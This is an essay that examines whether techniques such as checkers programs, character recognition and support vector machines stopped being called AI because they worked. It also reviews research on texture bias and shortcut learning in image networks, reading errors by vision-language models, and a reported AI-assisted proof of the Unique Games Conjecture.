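The history of checkers suggests that Schank was wrong about other problems. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) compares a program that Arthur Samuel of IBM began in the early 1950s with Chinook, which Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began in 1989. Samuel's program worked through goals and subgoals, learned from its wins and losses, and was soon beating him. Chinook searched at least 19 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and stored the outcome of all 443,748,401,247 positions with eight or fewer pieces. It became champion in 1994, when its human opponent withdrew because of illness, and by 2007 the group had proved that perfect play leads to a draw.

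Samuel's program sounds much more like AI than Chinook does, but brute-force methods like Chinook's also proved useful in bioinformatics and in optimisation, where the task is to find the best of many possible arrangements. They therefore meet the standard if it is whether a method extends to other problems. Programs that copied human thinking had been less fruitful up to 2012.

Chess programs also regained the name AI. DeepMind presented its recent chess networks as AI research, and few people objected that chess had been a solved problem since 1997. People may therefore call a new chess program AI even though earlier ones already worked. The method matters too, and European Commission guidance on AI law likewise uses it to exclude some traditional chess programs from the legal definition.

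### Two readings of the same history

If people do stop calling successful techniques AI, there are two possible explanations. Tesler and McCorduck thought that critics move the standard to avoid conceding that a machine is intelligent. But critics may instead have learned from the success that the task never needed intelligence, in which case they were right to change their minds.

In *No Ghost in the Machine*, Halpern takes the second view. He answers Pollack's complaint by reversing Arthur C. Clarke's remark that advanced technology looks like magic: "Any sufficiently explained magic is indistinguishable from technology". He also denies that Deep Blue really played chess, because the game tests human concentration, memory, stamina and the ability to see that a position resembles an earlier one. Deep Blue avoided all this by analysing every position from scratch at great speed. *American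 Scientist* likewise suggests that we should marvel at how much such machines do "without any genuine intelligence".

Halpern's view has a reasonable basis. People believed that chess needed intelligence because every good chess player they had met could also hold a conversation, plan a journey and learn a new game. Deep Blue could do none of these things. That was new information about chess, and it was reasonable to conclude that a machine can play well without the other abilities. This does not mean that grandmasters are unintelligent, because a person may use intelligence on a task that a machine can do without it, as a child does with long division.

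This argument, like the claim that deep learning only recognises patterns, becomes empty when a critic would make it after any success and the only reason for revising what counts as AI is that a machine did the task.

One kind of evidence that could tell the two readings apart is whether critics stated their standard in advance and kept to it. Jefferson and Polanyi asked for mastery of language in 1949. Gonçalves holds that language models can now pass Turing's test, and asks who would have claimed beforehand that learning and using language requires no intelligence. Anyone who makes that claim today needs to explain what the models lack, as Pearl and Marcus tried to do before the models arrived.

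It also matters whether success at a task brings other abilities. Chess programs could only play chess, which supports the second reading. Language models can also write programs and solve mathematical problems, so it is harder to argue that they succeeded because language was a narrow task.

An experiment could test why people deny that a working program is intelligent. Researchers could describe a program's method to two groups, telling one that the program beats the best human players and the other that it loses to beginners. If both groups deny that the method is intelligent, they object to the method itself. If only the first group does, they are changing their standard because the program works.

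Turing's idea that explanation removes the impression of intelligence is harder to test, because an explanation may reveal a trick. A person who learns that a program has 31 stored replies should think less of it. A fairer test would also give people an equally detailed account of how a human brain performs some task. If they then stop calling the human intelligent too, they are reacting to explanation in general.

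### What researchers have measured

Few studies address this view. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked the same people, before and after a machine mastered a task, whether the task needs intelligence. The closest evidence comes from an earlier series of experiments on human nature and a recent survey of researchers.

The psychologists Santoro and Monin used the name "AI effect" for a different finding, from four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants. According to Stanford's business school, about 800 people in the main test read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, then rated how essential each of 20 traits is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that people think machines lack, such as personality, morality and relationships.

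However, they did not give lower ratings to logic, memory or language, which people think machines also have. If people were quick to devalue whatever machines can do, these ratings should have fallen. The result is only indirect evidence, because a trait can be essential to being human without being a form of intelligence. The experiments also took place before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people.

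In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers, most of them academics, between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 29% agreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent. When asked what matters for intelligence, 86% chose generalisation, 83% chose adaptability and 83% chose reasoning. For each of these three criteria, between 54% and 59% thought that current systems lacked it.

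Some of the answers count against the idea that researchers choose whatever standard excludes machines. The easiest way to exclude a language model is to require a body, and 53% said that current systems lack one, but only 23% considered it important for intelligence. About 74% considered problem solving important, although only 32% said that current systems lack it, so many researchers value an ability that they do not deny to machines. They were also less sceptical about future systems built on similar technology, which suggests that they expect machines to get closer to the standard.

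On the other hand, the 16% who wanted to build intelligent systems were more likely to call the present ones intelligent. This fits Turing's view that whether something is judged intelligent depends partly on the observer, but people may also choose that goal because they already think the technology is promising. Højer and colleagues asked their questions only once, so their survey cannot show whether anyone's standard has changed. Asking the same researchers the same questions again after the systems have improved would begin to show this.

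## Whether character recognition and support vector machines really left AI

The AI effect explains what happened to a technique only if people called it AI at first and stopped because it worked. Historical records can test this, unlike a single survey, because they show what people called the technique before and after it worked. Character readers are the usual example. Support vector machines (SVMs) are a useful comparison because they came from the same laboratory as the best digit readers of the 1990s and also became routine tools.

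### How institutions could set the boundary

The rival explanation is that research communities, funders and sellers decide what counts as AI, so a technique can gain or lose the label without working any better or worse.

Bender explains why use of the name "AI" would depend on funding. Researchers keep working on speech, images and text when AI is out of fashion with funders, often without calling it AI, but the name is useful when AI is in fashion. Chatbots give people the impression of a mind behind the words, and a company can give an unrelated product some of that impression by calling it AI. Bender cites a figure that AI companies received 64% of the money invested in American start-ups in the first half of 2025.

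*Between the Booms*, an article by the historian Thomas Haigh in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how expert systems lost the AI label through commercial failure rather than success. In the 1980s, people used the term "expert system" for almost any program that automated a complex process with written rules. Sales then collapsed, and a connection with AI no longer attracted money. In the 1990s, companies sold the same basic idea as "business logic".

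Haigh also notes that ARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, classed its speech recognition programme of the 1970s as AI. IBM was developing a speech recogniser in the same decade but did not think of it as AI. Its system used large amounts of text to estimate how likely one word is to follow another. By 1984 it could transcribe a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe needed a whole night for each sentence. In 2011 IBM won a television quiz show with Watson, a program that looked for phrases statistically similar to the question, and this time it called the program AI.

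Researchers can also leave AI by choice. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, describes MACSYMA, a program that did algebra and calculus for physicists and engineers. It grew out of two AI projects, but its leaders said it was "not part of AI" and belonged to a branch of computer science called symbolic manipulation. They wanted the best mathematical analysis of each problem, whereas AI researchers of the time were more interested in rules of thumb. Believers in the AI effect could cite MACSYMA because it worked well, but they usually blame sceptical outsiders for the change of name, and here the builders made it themselves.

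The institutional explanation is easy to fit to any case afterwards, because somebody stands to gain from almost any label. Dates make it possible to test. If a community excluded a technique before it worked, its success cannot have been the reason for excluding it. If people with nothing to gain stopped calling a technique AI soon after it worked, the AI effect is the better explanation.

### Reading machines before AI had a name

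Commercial character readers are older than the term "artificial intelligence". History of Information's *David Shepard Invents the First OCR System "GISMO"* dates Shepard's machine to 1951. Shepard was a codebreaker at the Armed Forces Security Agency, the forerunner of the National Security Agency, and built "Gismo" in his spare time to turn printed messages into a form that computers could process. Whether it was the first OCR system depends on the definition, since inventors had patented reading devices in the 1920s.

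In 1952 Shepard and William Lawless Jr. founded the Intelligent Machines Research Corporation to sell the invention. According to the IT History Society, the company delivered the first several reading systems in commercial use, including one that *Reader's Digest* used in its book subscription department. McCarthy and colleagues proposed their workshop on artificial intelligence in 1955, so the word "intelligent" was already being used to sell character readers when the research field adopted it.

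These machines worked partly because their owners could control the text they were given. Farrington, which bought Shepard's business in 1959, used numerals that Shepard had designed and that later became standard on embossed credit cards. Within such limits the technology was soon good enough for clerical work. The American post office had OCR machines from 1965. In 1968 a library project listed in science.gov's *Sample records for optical character recognition* found two types of OCR reader acceptable for preparing library records.

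Character recognition also had its own industry by then. Staff of the US National Bureau of Standards surveyed the subject over several years and got much of their information from organisations that designed reading machines.

The earliest character readers were in use before anyone could have called them AI, so it is wrong to say that character readers were AI until they worked. That claim can only be about harder versions of the problem, such as reading any typeface or reading handwriting, which remained unsolved for much longer.

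### How AI and pattern recognition separated

Allen Newell's account is useful evidence of what researchers called AI in the 1950s and 1960s, but he warned readers that he was a partisan in parts of it. He and Herbert Simon had written some of the first symbolic AI programs.

In Newell's account, everyone who wanted to mechanise thinking in the early 1960s knew each other's work and attended the same conferences, in "one big, somewhat chaotic, scientific happening". They disagreed about what kind of system could describe intelligence. Some followed physics and engineering and used quantities that vary smoothly, such as the weights in Rosenblatt's Perceptron. Others used computer programs that manipulate symbols, such as the statements in a proof or the pieces on a chessboard. Newell thought this choice strongly shaped researchers' intuitions about which problems mattered. They could compare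 two theories of the same kind, but could hardly compare a theory about weights with one about symbols.

The two groups also differed in other ways. People who worked with continuous quantities mostly studied recognition, including character recognition, while people who worked with symbols studied games, puzzles and proofs. The first group wanted machines that learned, took ideas from the physiology of the brain, and often designed networks in which many units worked at once. The second wanted machines that performed well, took ideas from psychology, and mostly wrote programs that took one step at a time. By 1965, according to Newell, the first group had settled in departments of electrical engineering and the second in departments of computer science. Only the second group called its work AI. Newell thought that "pattern recognition and AI should be a single field".

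Part of this history resembles the AI effect. Newell writes that pattern recognition seemed to AI researchers to have little intellectual depth compared with problem solving. Some character readers already worked, and their success may have encouraged this judgement about whether a task needs intelligence. But the judgement also covered handwriting and speech, which no machine could handle well, so AI researchers did not look down on tasks only after machines had succeeded at them.

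Newell also noticed that people who doubted that machines could have minds kept moving to whichever ability seemed hardest to mechanise at the time, which is much closer to Tesler's original remark. The ability was purpose in the 1940s and intelligence in the 1950s. In the 1960s, when programs had begun to solve problems, some doubters said that machines could never really learn. Newell therefore supports both explanations, since outsiders moved their standard for intelligence as machines improved and researchers divided the field by method.

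### The 1971 decision

The second International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), then the field's main international meeting, took place in London in September 1971. According to Newell, the organisers decided there to stop accepting "pure pattern-recognition papers". He mentions the decision in a single sentence and says it reflected an existing state of affairs.

The conference's own lists of papers suggest that character recognition and pattern recognition were not completely separate from AI. ML Anthology's *IJCAI 1969* lists 63 papers from the first meeting. Five have "pattern recognition" in their titles, and another four are about reading characters, including one on handwritten numerals. IJCAI's *Proceedings of the Second International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1971) contains about 66 papers, of which eight have "pattern recognition" in their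 titles and another is about hand-printed numerals. That is about one paper in seven at both meetings, so the organisers were excluding an active part of their own conference. Seven of the eight pattern recognition papers in 1971 came from Japan, the Soviet Union and France, where the division between American university departments may have mattered less.

(The 1969 list also includes a joint paper on understanding sentences by Schank and Tesler, who would both become known for remarks about why people stop calling things AI.)

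The success of character recognition cannot explain this decision, because reading handwriting was still an unsolved problem in 1971, and machines would not sort handwritten addresses for another 25 years. The conference also kept other kinds of recognition that nobody had solved. In 1965 Lawrence Roberts, at MIT, had written a program that recognised solid shapes with flat faces, such as blocks and wedges, in photographs. Newell gives two reasons why AI researchers regarded this sort of work as their own. The program had to divide the scene into parts and describe it, whereas a character reader produced only a label. It also used knowledge of what the scene could contain. Both tasks suited programs that manipulated symbols.

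The 1971 meeting included work on recognising such shapes. The next one, in 1973, had sessions on computer vision and on perception for robots, but its announcement did not list pattern recognition as a major topic. Machines of the time could not find their way around an ordinary room or read an ordinary letter, but only the first problem stayed in AI. This seems to be because researchers used different methods for each.

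Researchers were still discussing the boundary between AI and pattern recognition in 1977, when IJCAI's proceedings included *AI and Pattern Recognition*, a one-page item by Rosenfeld, Feldman and colleagues (1977). By then pattern recognition had its own institutions. The newsletter of the International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR, 1988) had a circulation of 4,600, and its editor worked in a department of electronic and electrical engineering, as Newell's account would suggest.

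### Character readers after the exclusion

In 1976 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil introduced a reading machine for blind people. It scanned a printed page, recognised the letters and read the text aloud in a synthetic voice. Earlier commercial readers had needed particular typefaces, but this one could handle almost any ordinary print. By Schank's test of whether a method extends to the larger problem, it had a better claim to be called AI than its predecessors. It would be a good candidate for a single success that made people stop calling character recognition AI, except that the main AI conference had stopped accepting most such work five years earlier.

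Character recognition was back inside AI by 1987, at least for some people. The encyclopedia entry that Schank quoted appeared that year and dated the topic to 1962 or earlier, so it treated character recognition as having been part of AI all along, despite its exclusion. VisionBib's *C. Applications* lists two 1987 IJCAI papers by Srihari and coworkers, on reading cursive script and handwritten ZIP codes, and a third paper, on recognising whole words, at the American AI conference, AAAI. One title refers to "knowledge utilization" and another to "hypothesis testing". The papers presented reading as a problem of reasoning with knowledge, so they were not pure pattern recognition in the 1971 sense.

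Sellers also used the name AI. *Artificial Intelligence: As Applied to Text Entry Systems* (1987), a paper for the printing trade, describes a market for "AI-based" character recognition among printers, publishers and typesetters. Interest in AI was near its peak, since Haigh dates the highest attendance at AI conferences to 1986. Character readers were called AI again when the name was most valuable, which fits the institutional explanation well.

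The printing paper also contains some support for the AI effect. It reserves the term "AI" for systems that "will be able to" read several fonts on one page, several columns, and characters that touch or have broken apart. Machines that read one clean typeface had existed for over thirty years, and the authors evidently saw no need to call them AI. They used the term for the part of the job that ordinary reading machines could not yet do.

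During the 1990s most of this talk about AI disappeared. Character recognition had become a program that came with an office scanner. A 1993 article for teachers presented it as a software technology for desktop scanners, and Scientific American later described it as software that turns typed or handwritten characters into editable text. The term "optical character recognition", which had once covered all such software, had also narrowed by then. The AI effect predicts that character readers would lose the AI label once they worked. But AI was out of fashion throughout the decade, and companies were avoiding the name for everything, so the dates alone cannot show whether character readers lost the label because they worked or because it was unpopular.

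Reading tasks that machines still could not do provide a better test. In the early 2000s websites began asking visitors to type out distorted letters, to keep out automated programs. These puzzles are called CAPTCHAs, and the "T" stands for "Turing test". *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*, by Luis von Ahn and colleagues, set out the idea in 2003. At a time when reading a clean page by machine was routine office work, computer scientists called reading a distorted word a hard AI problem. Both tasks are character recognition, and the obvious difference is that machines could already do one of them. This is probably the best evidence in the history of OCR for the AI effect, although reading badly distorted words may also require more than reading clean ones, so the difference in names need not be arbitrary.

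Google used people's answers to distorted-text puzzles as training data for its own OCR. In 2014 it reported that a neural network could solve the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy, and it called this technology artificial intelligence. That doesn't fit so well with the idea that problems stop counting as AI once they are solved, because this form of character recognition was called AI more after it was solved. By then, deep learning had made AI fashionable again.

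Character recognition never left AI completely. The second edition of *The Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* still had an article on it in 1992, a year after Schank wrote that people no longer called it AI. Schomaker wrote *Reading Systems* (2007), an introduction to digital document processing, in the AI department of the University of Groningen. Other researchers preferred to meet on their own. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*, by Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, reports on a meeting that the American government organised for OCR alone. Its co-authors include Burges of Bell Labs and Jonathan Hull, who also co-wrote the 1987 papers on reading.

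The AI effect therefore explains only part of what happened to OCR. It explains everyday usage reasonably well, since people called difficult reading AI but not the reading that their scanners did. It does not explain the split among researchers, which happened before the difficult problems were solved and followed a disagreement over methods. Schank's statement that character readers stopped being AI because they worked fairly describes how his sponsors saw them, but as a history of the research it leaves out the 1971 decision.

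### What people called support vector machines

SVMs have a simpler history, since they were developed and published in fields other than AI. Vladimir Vapnik began the work that led to them in the 1960s, as a method of pattern recognition, at an institute for control science in Moscow. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik presented the 1992 version at a workshop on computational learning theory, and Cortes and Vapnik published theirs in the journal *Machine Learning*. Burges's 1998 introduction, which had "pattern recognition" in its title, appeared in the journal *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*.

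Varshney (2018), in *How an Electrical Engineer Became an Artificial Intelligence Researcher*, describes the same separation from the engineers' side. Neural networks, methods that combine many classifiers, and kernel methods (which include SVMs) developed mostly independently of core AI research. They were much the kind of work that the 1971 decision had kept out. According to Varshney, both researchers and outsiders considered symbolic AI to be AI, but machine learning only "if push came to shove". In industry, machine learning was called data mining, then advanced predictive analytics, and eventually data science.

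Oracle, for example, added an SVM to its database in the mid-2000s as part of a package called Oracle Data Mining. Companies could use the SVM to predict, for instance, which of their customers were likely to leave. The package did much the same job as an expert system might have done for a bank in the 1980s, but calling it AI would probably not have helped to sell it.

Haigh mentions the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's suggestion that "applied statistics" would have been a better name for AI, but objects that the methods that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics. The phrase does describe SVMs very well, because they are a statistical method with no symbols, no rules and no connection with psychology. A researcher who shared Newell's view of AI would have had no reason to call SVMs AI, before or after they worked.

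However, AI textbooks had begun to cover support vector machines (SVMs). The 2003 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook, included a section on kernel machines. But this was about ten years after SVMs had matched the best neural networks at recognizing digits from the mail, and the AI effect requires a method to be called AI before it succeeds.

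### The name spreads after 2012

Neural network researchers were also reluctant to call their work AI for a long time. In 1994 Haigh, then a student at Manchester, helped interview the university's AI research group. Its professor named neural networks as the most recent of the field's three "islands of success", while one of the seven members insisted that AI should stand for "automated inference". By then most work on neural networks took place outside AI, and Haigh says that until recently people were more likely to promote them as machine learning, deep learning or big data than as AI. The failures of the 1980s had damaged the name AI, and AI conference organisers were mostly interested in symbolic methods. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to help select its papers, but few were interested.

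AlexNet's success with photographs in 2012 changed this. To measure how quickly, Varshney counted the AAAI papers with "neural" in their titles. There were none in 2013, 6 in 2014, 7 in 2015, 30 in 2016, 29 in 2017 and 92 in 2018. AAAI grew from about 200 accepted papers to over 900 in the same years, but that growth does not fully explain the increase. By 2018 about one paper in ten had the word in its title. That year IJCAI met alongside the main conference on machine learning, which Varshney says would have been unthinkable a couple of years before.

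Varshney concludes that hype drove the change, because otherwise the increase would have started earlier. That doesn't quite follow, because researchers may have been waiting for evidence that the method worked on their own problems. AlexNet had shown that deep networks could classify photographs, but AI researchers who worked on planning or language had no special reason to care about that. Good results came around 2014 in translation and in 2016 in Go, so if researchers were waiting, one would expect a delay of about two to four years. The counts also cover only one word, so they miss papers with only "deep" or "convolutional" in the title. They are clear evidence that the boundary moved, but they don't establish whether hype or results caused the move.

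On either reading, this is the reverse of the AI effect. Neural networks worked, and people who had not called them AI began to do so.

Varshney's career is a clear case of an institution supplying the AI label while the work changed little. As a student he classified parts of images of envelopes, much as the postal researchers at Buffalo had. At IBM he published on predictive analytics in data mining, signal processing and machine learning, and did not think of himself as an AI researcher. He became one at the end of 2017, when IBM reorganised its research division. He says the content of his research stayed the same. But this is the experience of one person at one company.

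SVMs came to be called AI in the same way, as part of machine learning. Machine learning became famous through the successes of deep networks, which had overtaken SVMs at recognising images. Oracle, for example, went on to sell its package under the heading of advanced analytics, renamed it Oracle Machine Learning in 2019, and in 2024 added "AI" to the name of its database, which became Oracle Database 23ai. A customer who had used the package's SVM since the 2000s would by then have been running the same classifier in a database labelled AI.

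The main meaning of "AI" may since have shifted again, towards programs that generate text and images, though the evidence for this is less direct than Varshney's counts. Haigh treats the present boom as one of "generative AI", and Bender thinks that sellers of other AI products rely on the impression of intelligence that chatbots give. People also now say "traditional AI" or "predictive AI" for programs that only classify or forecast, and "classical machine learning" for SVMs and other methods that came before deep learning. They need the word "traditional" only if "AI" alone has started to suggest something else, just as nobody spoke of acoustic guitars before there were electric ones. But people still use the older sense. Bender's list of the technologies that people called AI in 2025 includes programs that predict the shapes of proteins, choose chess moves, recommend products and match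 photographs of faces.

Support vector machines (SVMs) had been reliable and familiar for well over a decade before people began to call them AI. If people stop calling them AI, it is therefore unlikely to be because SVMs work and everyone is used to them. Believers in the AI effect might still give that explanation, as they do for character readers. But SVMs gained the label in the 2010s because a rival method, deep learning, succeeded. If they lose it, the most likely reason is that a descendant of deep learning has drawn attention away from everything else.

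## Whether current neural networks do more than recognise patterns

If deep networks are just larger character-recognition programs that only match regularities in their training data, they should do well on new inputs with the same regularities and badly when those regularities change. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on networks that do one job, such as sorting photographs. Those results may not carry over to chatbots and other general models, which need separate tests.

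### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested a common assumption among researchers, that a photograph classifier recognises a cat roughly as people do, by combining edges into ears and legs and then into a whole animal. They studied convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, the photograph collection used in the 2012 contest that AlexNet won. They made 1,280 images in which shape and surface texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People in a laboratory saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories. Four networks classified the same images.

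Some test images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, AlexNet 42.9%, and ResNet-50, a newer and more accurate network, 22.1%. ResNet-50 usually labelled the cat with elephant skin an elephant.

The cause was mostly the training data. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show a whole object, had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs, compared with 93% for ResNet-50. Small surface details were enough to score well, so training did little to make networks learn anything else. Geirhos and colleagues redrew the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time.

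The 2018 experiment had some faults. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, so the image contained more texture than shape. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the first objection. Removing the background texture raised the same networks' shape scores.

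Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. They cut each photograph into 36 tiles and shuffled them to destroy the shapes of parts. They smoothed the surfaces but kept the edges to weaken texture. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| Viewer | Tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|
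| People | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 76% | 95% |

The older network depended on small pieces of shape more than on texture, so the title of the 2018 paper was too strong. But the network still did much worse than people when those pieces were out of place. Better training closed much of the gap, and CLIP was about as robust as people. In the same study, networks trained on medical images relied heavily on colour, and networks trained on aerial photographs relied on texture. A network uses whichever features are useful for its training data, as one would expect on the pattern-recognition view.

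How a network learns matters as well as the data. Babies' sight is blurred and faded at first and sharpens over years. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) describes a ResNet-50 trained on photographs that gained sharpness, colour and contrast on the same schedule as human sight from birth to age 25. On the 2018 test, this raised the share of shape choices from 34% to 90%, about the level of a four-year-old. A milder version reached 70% and was also slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than the standard network. Most of the gain came from contrast, whereas earlier researchers had concentrated on blur.

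*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that most of the recent networks it tested could separate an object from its background by shape, and that several did so even when the textures were random. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image classifiers still favoured texture, while those that also learned from language relied more on shape. Networks trained only to sort photographs into categories therefore still usually favour texture, but this is not a fixed limit of neural networks.

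### Shortcuts

Texture is one example of what Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a shortcut, a rule that works on the usual tests but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned position rather than shape. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere, could not have taken this shortcut.

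A rule based on shape, a rule based on position and a rule that counts white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit the network's training images equally well. A person would choose shape because of what they already know about stars and moons.

Practical systems have made the same mistake. A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token that staff placed on the scan, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others. Testing it on held-back X-rays could not have exposed this, since they came from the same hospitals. The digit readers in the NIST competition had failed in a similar way on the students' handwriting.

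Animals also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. A learner that takes a shortcut may therefore still be capable of something better, but a good test score is weak evidence of what a learner knows.

Larger collections of photographs have not removed the problem. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces in photographs that people cannot see, such as those left by compression settings. They defined 22 compression settings and assigned one to each category, then varied how often photographs in that category used it. The more consistent the link, the more the networks relied on it. Their accuracy rose on test photographs with the same link and fell on ordinary ones. Weaker links occur naturally.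 In a collection of web photographs, for instance, pictures of football tend to come from longer lenses than pictures of plots of land. Blurring some training images and changing their colours made the networks much less sensitive to such traces.

Networks that control robots have a version of the problem too. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes an experiment that paired each group of tasks with one camera position during training, then broke that pairing for the test. One version of the control program never completed the assigned task and often did the task previously paired with the camera position instead. A version with improved training succeeded 58% of the time and rarely made this mistake.

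### Fresh test sets

Shortcuts can also go unnoticed in a test that thousands of researchers have used for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They used pictures from the same website and period, and paid online workers to check the labels. Every network's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new set. The best network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%.

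Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder than the old ones. If the networks had instead lost accuracy because researchers had tuned them to the old photographs, the newest networks, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less than the others, and the ranking hardly changed. A classifier of the kind that researchers used before deep learning also lost 11 points, so the drop was not peculiar to neural networks.

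Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained most of the drop in accuracy in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. To match the difficulty of the old and new photographs, the first team had scored each photograph by the share of workers who agreed that it showed the labelled object. Each photograph received only a limited number of answers, so some doubtful photographs got high scores by luck. The pool of new photographs contained more doubtful ones, so the new test set ended up harder than its scores suggested. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Articles that cite the original drop as proof that image classifiers do not generalise therefore use a figure about three times too large.

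Predictions based on the pattern-recognition view have held up well for single-task networks. As predicted, these networks rely on regularities that people ignore, although the effects are smaller than first reported and better training reduces them.

### How a vision-language model reads a page

Programs used to split document reading into separate tasks. The cheque reader of the 1990s found the amount, cut it into pieces and classified the pieces in separate steps. By the 2010s many programs read a whole line at once, but they still had to find the lines first and pass the results to other programs to handle tables and columns.

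A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, can read a page without separate steps or marked boundaries between letters. It divides the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Many layers then combine information from different patches. A language model writes out the text one token at a time, choosing each token based on the patches and the text so far. The same network can put a table into a spreadsheet format, translate the page or identify which invoice on it is overdue.

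The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, tests such systems on about 1,400 documents with some 7,000 yes-or-no checks. For example, a check might be whether a certain sentence appears in the output, or whether a number is under the right column heading. The institute's own model, olmOCR 2, passed 82% of the checks in October 2025. It passed 85% of the checks on tables, but only 48% on old scans, such as typewritten or handwritten historical letters.

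These models also make errors that older character-recognition systems could not. In 2025 the institute's researchers reported that general models, given only the image of a page, sometimes completed a sentence that the page had cut off and sometimes invented longer passages where the image was unclear.

A model that has learned which words are likely can replace a misspelling with a word that is not on the page. Suppose an old letter contains "recieve", and the ink fits this spelling 20 times better than it fits "receive". If "receive" is 1,000 times as common in the model's training text, the combined odds favour "receive" by 50 to 1, and the model writes that instead. It does not literally do this sum, but learning to predict likely text pushes it towards the same answer. If the ink were clearer and fitted the misspelling 10,000 times better, the model would copy the error. Knowing which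 words are likely helps with reading a smudged word, but relying on likelihood is dangerous for an account number, where a likely digit is no better than an unlikely one.

Older technology could also produce plausible text that was not on the page. In 2013 the computer scientist David Kriesel found that some Xerox scanners were changing digits in documents, for example turning a 6 into an 8. To save space, the scanners stored one picture of each small shape and reused it wherever they found a similar one. This method, essentially template matching, could only swap a symbol for one that looked like it, whereas a vision-language model can add a sentence.

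These errors fit well with the view that deep learning is only pattern recognition, since they tend towards what is common in the training data. That view was less useful for predicting how many different things one network would be able to do with a page. A system that can use context can also cope better with odd letterforms, and Hofstadter thought that recognising these might draw on anything a person knows.

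### A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

The same kind of network writes software, often by running its own code, reading the error messages and trying again. It also proves theorems. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a large set of results from an unreleased model, which it described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

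The conjecture is about puzzles in which a player gives each point in a network one of several colours. Each connection between two points has a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. Suppose the points are A, B and C, and the colours are 0, 1 and 2, with 0 coming after 2. The rules are that B is one more than A, C is one more than B, and A is one more than C. Starting from A = 0 gives B = 1 and C = 2, which satisfies all three rules. If the last rule is changed to "A is two more than C", A would have to be 1, which contradicts the starting value of 0. Every other starting colour also leads to a contradiction, so the best possible colouring satisfies two of the three rules.

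Even for a huge puzzle, it is easy to find out whether a colouring can satisfy all the rules, by trying each colour for one point and following the rules from there. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard if a few rules may fail. Under his conjecture, for any small number ε, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some colouring satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules from puzzles in which no colouring satisfies more than a share ε. If ε is 1%, for example, these shares are 99% and 1%. "NP-hard" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

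The Max-Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many connections as possible between them. An algorithm from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, and the same holds for many other problems where researchers had spent years looking for small improvements.

Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of the proof reached Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a leading expert on the Unique Games conjecture, on September 11. Minzer and two graduate students had a proof of a weaker result, about puzzles in which a colour can match up to four others. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that they finished a 95-page paper in three days so that it would appear before OpenAI's. The paper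 came out of about seven years of work.

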